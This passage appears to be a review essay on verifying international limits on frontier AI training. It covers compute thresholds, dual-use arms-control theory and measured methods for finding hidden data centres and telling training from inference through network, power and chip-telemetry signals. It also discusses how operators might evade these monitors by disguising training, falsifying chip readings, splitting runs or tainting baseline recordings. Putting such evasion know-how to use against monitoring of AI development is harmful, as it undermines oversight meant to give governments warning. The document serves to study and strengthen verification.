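# Dual-Use Ambiguity and Plausible Deniability in Monitoring State AI Development

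## What an AI agreement would limit and what a monitor can see

Dual-use ambiguity and plausible deniability both make it harder to check whether a state is keeping an agreement to limit its development of artificial intelligence (AI). Dual-use ambiguity means that an observation, such as a data centre running at full power, is about as likely under permitted activity as under prohibited activity. Plausible deniability is the ability of an accused state to offer an innocent explanation that others cannot disprove or choose not to contest. Both arise because the equipment and people needed to build the most capable AI systems also do ordinary commercial work. They are also a problem for states that comply, which may have no way to show it.

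No agreement of this kind exists yet, so writers on the subject reason from the history of arms control, formal models and hypothetical treaties. Readers need a few technical terms to follow their arguments.

### Training, inference and compute thresholds

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets or changes those weights. Inference is the computation that runs a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a customer, without changing the weights. Frontier training produces or improves a model at or near the most capable yet built. Proposals to limit AI development mostly target frontier training and leave inference unrestricted, because companies sell inference.

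Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the chips actually reach (their utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

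A compute threshold is a limit or reporting duty that applies to training runs above a stated number of FLOP. If an agreement set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the run in the example would exceed it. At 20% utilisation, the same chips would complete half as many operations over the same hundred days and stay below it, so an outsider could not tell from an accurate chip count alone whether the run had crossed the threshold. The total number of operations would not show what they were for either. The chips could have spent the hundred days answering customers' questions, which also uses an enormous number of FLOP but does not train a model.

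Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the usual defence of compute thresholds, that a large frontier training run is a fairly visible industrial event. It takes chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished and in use. He does not claim that the measure will last. Compute is only a warning sign of capability, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. More efficient algorithms let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations, so a run below the threshold may produce a model the threshold was meant to catch. Developers can also add abilities at the inference stage, by letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem, with no new training run to count.

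### A reference case

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, also supplies a worked example precise enough to reason with. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation on covered chips, meaning the chip types that the agreement lists. The agreement prohibits any run above the threshold that a party has not declared and opened to monitoring. It sets no ceiling. A state may train a model as large as it likes, provided that it gives notice, so what each side gains is warning of what the other is doing. (A stricter treaty would forbid the large runs outright. Its monitors would face much the same question of fact, namely whether a run above the threshold took place.)

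National law in each country requires AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to generate records of chip use that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests a breach, the secretariat requests managed access, which is a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

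Daley's hypothetical treaty assumes that both governments want warning, which he does not try to prove. He thinks this plausible if both expect development to continue, if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency scramble to catch up would do more harm than concealment is worth. If a large enough lead would bring a decisive and lasting advantage, the assumption fails for the state that is ahead, which would be giving something away, though the state that is behind would still welcome warning. Daley therefore calls his analysis diagnostic if no bargain is available. He also concedes that two parties are too few, because other countries host relevant chips, cloud services and capacity for training spread over several sites.

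A party accused of violating such a treaty would claim that the computation was inference, or a set of unrelated smaller runs that each fell below the threshold. It would not deny owning the chips or using the power.

### Monitoring, verification and two kinds of error

Monitoring gathers evidence about conduct, and verification judges from that evidence whether a party complies. The evidence often leaves that judgment open. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Some inspections would be needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept, not from a technical measurement, and each extra visit was also a chance to spy. The talks on a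 comprehensive ban failed partly because of this disagreement, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

A monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm over innocent conduct. With given instruments, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. In an invented example, one of 200 large computing clusters hides an undeclared run, and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it but wrongly flags 5% of innocent clusters. It will then flag about ten innocent clusters along with the guilty one, and more than nine in ten accusations will be false. If the monitor demands stronger evidence, so that it flags only one innocent cluster in 200, it may catch the real violation only half the time. Real rates for AI clusters could be better or worse. But where violations are rare, even a good monitor accuses mostly the innocent, which is why a denial by itself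 carries little information.

Timing also matters because, as Daley points out, a regime that detects a training run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

How much a monitor sees depends on whether the other side helps. In unilateral monitoring, a state relies on its own collection, mainly through national technical means (satellites and other remote systems). Large data centres are promising targets because their buildings, power supply and cooling are hard to hide. From outside, though, a monitor can tell that a lot of computing is going on but learns little about its purpose. In cooperative monitoring, the inspected state agrees to let the monitor see inside. According to Daley, a monitor checking whether a declared run stayed below a threshold might want data on chip inventories, how the chips are connected, their utilisation, network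 traffic and perhaps the training workload itself. The same data would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

Researchers have proposed tools that would confirm compliance while disclosing less information. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the approaches into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

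Better tools would not by themselves settle what level of assurance is adequate. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and illustrates it with cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The physics was sound, but whether a state could do this undetected depended on geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban therefore assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest, while supporters assumed conditions that made it hard. A compute threshold could be disputed in the same way. Its negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared run the regime must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how to add up the compute in a run that a developer has split among several sites. Measurement can narrow the range of sensible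 answers, but governments would still have to choose within that range.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

Neither government has announced anything close to the reference case. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that by the end of President Xi Jinping's subsequent visit to Washington, they had agreed to make the dialogue a standing one, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts side by side.

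The channel would carry news of accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst who spoke to VOA, the American public broadcaster, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. The governments would first have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would have to find out about incidents themselves. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian daily Delo, observes that no federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China the state has ample power over its technology companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill. These gaps matter for the reference case, whose first stage is a domestic legal duty to keep and hand over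 records, because a secretariat would have nothing to compare until that duty was in place.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The article does not call the dialogue or the channel arms control because neither restrains AI development or includes any means of verification or enforcement.

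A further understanding followed in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech site Volný pointed out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*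 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. It is unclear, for example, whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and places no limit on training.

The governments planned to continue the dialogue with a second round on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recorded that Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful to a future treaty but would fall far short of one.

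This partly fits Daley's assumption that both sides want warning. Each government has accepted that it would like to hear about the other's accidents, and Bessent has spoken in favour of moving from opacity towards transparency. But a state gives up much less by reporting an accident than by announcing its next training run, and neither government has offered to do the latter. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes a post about AI from before the September summit, in which Trump said he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects the September results are already near the most the relationship can bear, with the United States ahead and China close enough to believe it can catch up. Daley expects the leader to lose interest under roughly these conditions,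 if it also believes its lead will prove decisive.

### Three shared inputs

The physical difficulty of monitoring would remain even if the political mood changed. Frontier training uses three inputs, and permitted work needs all three as well.

Chips are the easiest of the three to count, but counting them does not show who uses them or for what. The United States licenses some sales of advanced chips to China. On 16 November it tightened its restrictions, which now also cover data centres in third countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. A state's usable supply therefore includes chips it does not own and which may never enter its territory.

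A single computing cluster in a data centre may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, as Daley notes. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast the missile silo, which has one purpose and a fixed location, with the fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places the computing cluster somewhere between the two, because it is as easy to find as a silo but its use is nearly as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

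Researchers leave the least evidence for a monitor to find. An analyst can track hiring and publications and compare them with satellite images and power-use data. But the engineers who know how to run a very large training job are largely the same people who maintain a company's existing models and improve its products, so they can move from permitted to prohibited work without changing employer, building or job title.

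## Dual-use ambiguity

Suppose a monitor learns that a large data centre has run at full power for three months. Whether this should raise suspicion depends on two probabilities: how likely the observation would be if the state were violating the agreement, and how likely it would be if the state were complying. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | violation) / P(observation | compliance)

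A high likelihood ratio is evidence against the state, and a ratio well below 1 is evidence in its favour. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is equally likely either way and should not change the monitor's view. An observation is more ambiguous the closer its ratio is to 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a violation before an observation by the likelihood ratio to give the odds afterwards. For example, a monitor might think there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating, which means odds of 1 to 19, and then see a warning sign that appears in 80% of violations. If the sign also appears in 10% of innocent cases, the ratio is 8, the odds rise to 8 to 19, and the probability of cheating rises to about 30%. That might justify asking for a visit. But if commercial work looks so much like prohibited work that 60% of innocent cases show the sign, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the probability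 stays below 7%, even though the sign still appears in 80% of violations.

A high false-alarm rate also hurts a state that complies. With the 10% rate, the state will usually show no warning sign, and its clean record lowers suspicion from 5% to about 1.2%. With the 60% rate, it has only a 40% chance of a clean record, which would lower suspicion only to about 2.6%.

Collecting more evidence helps if the pieces are independent. Eleven independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would together push a 5% suspicion past even odds. But outward signs such as power use, heat and network traffic tend to rise together when a data centre's chips are working hard, so a monitor who has measured the power learns little more from the heat. One innocent cause, such as a surge of customers, would explain all of them.

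A monitor may see a site clearly and still be unable to tell what it is for, so ambiguity in this sense is different from concealment. It also depends as much on the observation as on the technology. A satellite photograph of a computing cluster may have a ratio near 1, while a trustworthy record of what the chips computed would have a very high one. Closer access can therefore resolve the ambiguity in principle, but it also reveals other things.

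### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, built a theory of arms control around this problem. Nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, and earlier writers mostly treated "dual use" as a yes-or-no property, which puts armoured vehicles in the same class as nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe measure it on two dimensions. The first is distinguishability, by which they mean how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely a monitor has to look. The second is integration, which determines how much damage that monitoring can do.

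They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A warship differs from a merchant ship in size, shape and material, whereas some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
- **Development pathways.** Military and civilian versions may need different equipment and production methods, or may share them almost to the end.
- **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s the superpowers launched space rockets from open pads and kept missiles in underground silos at isolated ranges.
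- **Conversion speed.** If turning a civilian asset into a military one takes a long time, other states have a better chance of noticing before the job is finished.

A technology can score high on one attribute and low on another, in which case Vaynman and Volpe decide which matters most.

Vaynman and Volpe describe integration by two attributes, the range and variety of a technology's uses and its marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread. They adapt these from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. An inspector who examines a widely used technology will see things outside the agreement, because other equipment relies on the same technology or stands next to it. They give the example of a treaty limiting armed drones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that none was secretly building armed ones, and would learn more about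 the country's wartime production capacity and possibly its trade secrets. By contrast, a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately because they assume governments care most about protecting their forces and almost as much about their economies.

The two dimensions combine to form four cells. The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe predict for each cell and how many historical episodes they place in it.

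| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Best prospects: monitors need little extra access, and access reveals little (2 episodes) | Modest prospects: inspection is risky, but states can often do without it or restrict it (16 episodes) |
| **Low distinguishability** | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspection but can tolerate it (6 episodes) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspection and cannot tolerate it (5 episodes) |

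The predictions apply when other things are equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the balance of power and domestic politics, as well as technology, affect whether states reach an agreement.

### How they tested the theory

Vaynman and Volpe set out to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform since the industrial revolution. They drew on existing lists of military innovations and critical technologies, then checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They excluded components, logistics, means of production and technologies that only improve other weapons. This left 24 technologies, from artillery to cyber weapons. Five of these changed character over time, so Vaynman and Volpe split each into two periods, for a total of 29 episodes.

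For each episode, they defined the technology, traced its development, and rated it high or low on the two dimensions. They then looked at whether states had tried to limit it, what any agreement provided for, and what negotiators had said about detecting violations and protecting secrets. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral, and none contradicts it.

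This is a good record, but the coding involves a lot of judgment. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings. In both, military uses are few, civilian uses are many, and the two are hard to distinguish. Yet they put chemical technology in the cell where intrusive inspection should be possible, and biotechnology in the dead zone. These placements match the outcomes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection regime, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verification, and the Soviet Union violated it for years. Vaynman and Volpe justify the placement of chemical technology by the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. If they had put both technologies in the same cell, one of the two treaties would have fit their theory poorly.

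The dead zone also contains only five episodes. For one of them, motor vehicles, the summary table records no agreement and, unlike the entries for cyber weapons, drones and space, mentions no attempt to reach one. If few governments ever wanted to limit motor vehicles, the lack of a treaty is weak evidence that dual use prevented one.

### Missiles, nuclear fuel and satellites

The histories are more persuasive than the totals because some show a technology moving from one cell to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites. But American intelligence analysts had reported in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launching facilities, so finding a rocket on a pad did not show what it was for. Washington asked to inspect both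 missile and space-launch sites, Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s, American analysts could easily tell space rockets from missiles. Space rockets had become larger, still used liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of that decade, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union to limit intercontinental missiles. Some scholars credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that in the 1971 American intelligence estimate, analysts pointed to physical differences between the rockets and their launch facilities, which had little to do with sharper cameras. This is reasonable evidence, but satellites were also improving in those years and the superpowers were reaching parity in strategic forces, so it is hard to say how much each change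 contributed.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear fuel have remained hard to distinguish because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and both kinds of programme follow much the same path until the last stage. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility, but that what happened inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore let states without nuclear weapons produce fissile material, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency could verify its peaceful use.

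States could accept these inspections because nuclear technology had few uses and was usually separate from other technology. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. But its officials raised no security risk beyond the civilian nuclear programme, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

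Battleships were easy to distinguish from merchant vessels, which never carried such heavy guns and armour. But inspecting shipyards would have revealed a lot, because navies and merchants used ships for a great many purposes. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, and each power relied on its own intelligence services to check compliance.

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons are the main evidence for the dead zone. Space technology was at first an easy subject for arms control because early satellites did few things and American analysts were good at telling what Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, had no verification provisions because American officials thought their own intelligence would be enough.

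In the 1970s spacecraft became more capable, and it became harder to tell what they were for. One that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for intelligence, navigation and targeting, and commercial satellite services spread. In August 1977, as the Carter administration prepared its position on banning anti-satellite weapons, senior officials recognised that a ban would be extremely difficult to verify because so many systems built for other purposes could serve as weapons.

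The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as one. The Americans insisted that they would never use it that way, but struggled to devise any provision that would let the Soviets check. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might hide weapons. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which is usually treated as the end of détente. In June 1979, the two governments had signed the second SALT agreement, which covered missiles they could identify. Because the political relationship was the same in both negotiations, this comparison is the best evidence that the technology mattered.

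The evidence from the 1980s is less clear. The United States rejected new proposals that the Soviet Union made early in the decade. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions had anti-satellite capabilities. It added that cooperative measures that might help with verification could compromise American space systems and harm civilian uses of space. Another round in the late 1980s also failed, even as the two governments worked out detailed inspections for missiles.

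All this fits the theory, but it also fits a government that did not want a ban. Vaynman and Volpe note in their online appendix that the United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon of its own in 1985. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can present a political objection as an engineering requirement. Official statements about verification do not show whether the objection behind them is political or technical.

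### The argument that AI falls in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe turn to AI in their conclusion, where they predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. The argument has four steps:

1. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, since any sign of their purpose lies buried in the source code.
2. Even if distinct military uses emerge, outsiders will need access to the inner workings of the systems to recognise them.
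3. Armed forces and the civilian economy will both use AI widely, as part of many other capabilities.
4. Access to the algorithms could therefore expose other weapons and commercial products, so states will refuse it.

If all four steps hold, no agreement on military AI can reveal enough to catch violations without revealing more than states will accept. Vaynman and Volpe expect this to remain true even after governments better understand what AI can do, and if the leading powers reach parity.

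Later writers add some support. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) lower the cost of repurposing civilian AI for military use. Easier conversion strengthens the first step. *Dual Use Deception* (2024), an announcement by Stanford's CISAC of a talk by Vaynman and Volpe, explicitly places foundation models in the dead zone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same two dimensions and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

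None of this is a finding from the data, which cover 24 technologies but not AI. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, and they exclude enabling technologies that cannot serve as weapons or platforms in their own right. Their appendix briefly rates some of the excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, and finds both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty has ever limited either, but Vaynman and Volpe do not count this as support for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting such technologies. Governments negotiating over compute would presumably have concluded that they now had something to gain, so the absence of earlier treaties on chips does not show that one is impossible.

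The argument also does not fit the kind of agreement that Daley describes. Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with telling military AI from civilian AI, but a compute threshold applies to both. An undeclared training run above the threshold is a breach whether the resulting model plans air strikes or writes advertisements, so a monitor needs to know the size of the run but not the model's purpose. It might be able to learn the size from records of chip use, without any access to source code. The first two steps therefore do not apply as written to an agreement of this kind.

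Much of the difficulty returns when monitors try to tell whether a cluster is doing frontier training or permitted work such as inference. A company buys and installs the same chips for both, and it can switch between them by running different software, without any construction that a satellite could see. The two are hard to distinguish from outside on all four attributes. They may be easier to distinguish from inside if they leave different traces in power use and network traffic.

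Frontier training needs so many chips that monitors can rule out most data centres. This helps somewhat, but scale alone does not establish what a particular cluster is doing. American officials in 1967 had much the same problem with nuclear plants, which they could often find but whose purpose they could not judge from outside.

Frontier AI training looks a lot like nuclear fuel in how easily its civilian and military uses can be distinguished, and states did manage to regulate nuclear fuel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) develops this comparison. Both kinds of monitoring have to detect the misuse of equipment that has legitimate purposes, and inspectors could account for advanced chips much as they do for uranium. But nuclear inspectors have never had to establish what a computer was being used for, and it is unclear whether AI would involve so many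 sites that verification would be too expensive.

The larger difference is that a computing cluster might also run a country's intelligence analysis and its companies' most valuable products, while a uranium enrichment plant does not. This integration makes the third and fourth steps of the argument harder to dismiss. Better verification tools may reduce what inspectors learn about the cluster's other work, but Daley regards it as conjecture that they could prove compliance without revealing anything else when the other side is a capable state.

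Governments have some control over how severe this problem is. If a state kept its military and intelligence computing at separate sites, inspections of its commercial clusters would expose mainly commercial secrets. Frontier training would then resemble the chemical industry, which has many civilian uses and few military ones. Chemical companies lobbied for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets, but the Chemical Weapons Convention still established an intrusive inspection regime. However, the military sites would stay closed to inspectors, so a state could hide a training run there. A rival would need some other assurance about those sites, or would need to know they were too small for a run above the threshold.

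The dead zone is a reasonable warning about AI, especially where commercial and military work share the same machines. The evidence cannot support calling it "insurmountable", particularly for a limit on the size of training runs.

### Regulating behaviour instead

Where a technology falls in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus more on managing behaviour than on limiting capabilities. A monitor would then watch for the effects of a state's actions and would not need to know what the state has built or possesses. Under a rule against attacking satellites, for instance, nobody would have to determine whether a repair spacecraft was secretly a weapon unless someone used it as one. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies in general without limiting their development.

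This approach works best when the prohibited act leaves visible effects, but some rules on the use of AI prohibit acts that do not. The understanding that Bessent described in November, to keep humans involved in major military operations, is a rule about behaviour, but it has its own dual-use problem because an outside observer who sees the result of a strike cannot tell whether a commander approved it or a machine selected the target alone.

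Under a rule on behaviour, states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge is the main drawback. They think this may be tolerable, given how much of the detection and disclosure problem the rule avoids. How tolerable it is depends on what a state fears. If it fears a single attack or accident, the rule at least establishes what counts as a violation and may deter the next one. But if it fears that a rival will gain a lasting advantage by secretly training a far more capable model, the rule offers no protection until the rival uses the model, and neither government gets the advance warning that Daley's agreement was meant to provide.

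## Permitted and prohibited computing in the same data centre

A state could break an agreement like Daley's in three ways. It could train at a site it never declared. It could train at a declared site and describe the work as something else, such as inference. Or it could divide one large run among several firms or countries so that no part reaches the threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing, which includes both hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips.

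To catch a hidden site, a monitor has to find the building. At a declared site, it already knows the location and has to find out what the chips are doing. When a run is divided among several sites, the monitor may have accurate records from every site and still not know that they belong to the same run.

### Finding an undeclared site

An outside observer can look for a data centre's building, cooling equipment and power supply, and can track chip purchases. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second.

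A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The building could cover as little as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

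Electricity records also become less useful when a monitor is looking for smaller data centres. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the 0.1 MW threshold, a monitor would also have to rule out millions of ordinary commercial customers.

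Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. Their conclusion rests on a single open project, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better.

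The smaller sites matter more if the compute threshold is low. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about 87 days, while 1,000 would need almost two and a half years. At that threshold, a site too small for satellites to recognise would also be too slow to be much use by itself. But the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in a month.

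Purchase records can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may have no traceable owner. They think it would be difficult to conceal a site with 100,000 H100s, but they cannot rule it out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing customs and financial records with the needs of declared sites, since a large surplus of imported chips would be suspicious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings.

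These signs show at most that a site is large enough for a prohibited run, not whether it is used for training or inference. The concealment is some evidence of a prohibited run, since a company that only serves customers has little reason to hide its data centre, but an intelligence agency has reasons to hide one whether or not it trains models there.

### Telling training from inference at a declared site

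In conventional large-scale training, many copies of a model process different batches of data at the same time. Each copy calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to adjust every weight to reduce the model's errors. The copies exchange and average their gradients, all make the same update and move on to the next batch. In inference, the copies do not need to coordinate because each answers its own requests.

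Gradient exchange therefore produces far more network traffic than inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each copy of the model must send about 1.3 trillion bytes and receive the same amount at every update. If an update takes ten seconds, that is about 270 billion bytes a second in total. A group of 72 chips running inference at 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per chip per second sends out only about 1.4 million bytes a second.

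Training also makes power draw rise and fall regularly. The chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients, and in a large run they all do this in step, about once a second. Running near full power is, by itself, only weak evidence of training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the rated power unused at its peaks and inference about 21%, but this margin depends on how busy the service is and how the operator manages its equipment.

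In 2026, researchers tested several ways of detecting these traces. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two machines with two chips each. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single chip. Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) used a similar probe but compared its signal with recordings of the operator's declared work, so he needed no examples of prohibited work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

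| Evidence | Basis | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | Measured on four chips | About 100,000 times the traffic of inference | One low-communication method tried; it still stood out |
| Built-in chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Measured in 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.9% detected, with 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% detected for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
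| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Measured on one chip | 97% accuracy in sorting training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three of four disguises |
| Comparison with declared work (Kimpson) | Measured on one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged | At least 99.9% of samples flagged, and all 188 episodes hidden within inference |
| Meter for the whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | Strongest disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but at most 13% of runs observed for a day |

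The figures for built-in chip readings give a likelihood ratio of about 32 (a 98.9% detection rate divided by a 3.06% false-alarm rate). If a monitor starts with a 5% suspicion, one alarm raises it to about 63%, and a clean reading lowers it to about 0.06%. If the state can use the hardest disguises and the monitor detects only 43% of them at the same false-alarm rate, a clean reading lowers a 5% suspicion only to about 3%, so an honest state gets less credit for it.

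The 43% figure comes from a severe test. Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study an earlier version of the detector, then tested the improved detector on a disguise it had not been trained on. After they trained it on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. But all their figures depend on the operator being unable to falsify the chip's readings, which would require secure hardware that does not yet exist. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify the traffic figures in their version, which runs on the operator's own machines. An external current probe or power meter avoids this weakness if the operator cannot tamper with it.

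Kimpson's method depends on the quality of the original recordings. If they leave out a permitted activity, the monitor raises constant alarms and the inspectors can see that something is wrong. But if the operator was training while the inspectors made the recordings, the method may later miss training without any sign of trouble. False alarms would also add up in a large data centre. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals before accusing anyone.

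The whole-site meter is more practical to install, but the evidence for it is weaker. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large data centre, so they generated the power signals from a model and chose the size of the inference signal themselves. Their meter detects a regular cycle, so it would also react to other work with a similar cycle. Their most useful result may be that, in small-scale training, the most effective disguise forced the operator to use 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. A state that needed that much more compute might still cheat, but it would take longer and need more chips, which would give the monitor other chances to notice.

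### Measuring how much computing took place

Because a compute threshold permits small training runs, the monitor also has to estimate the number of operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham ask how closely power measurements can do this. They start from a simple relation:

P = rF + P₀

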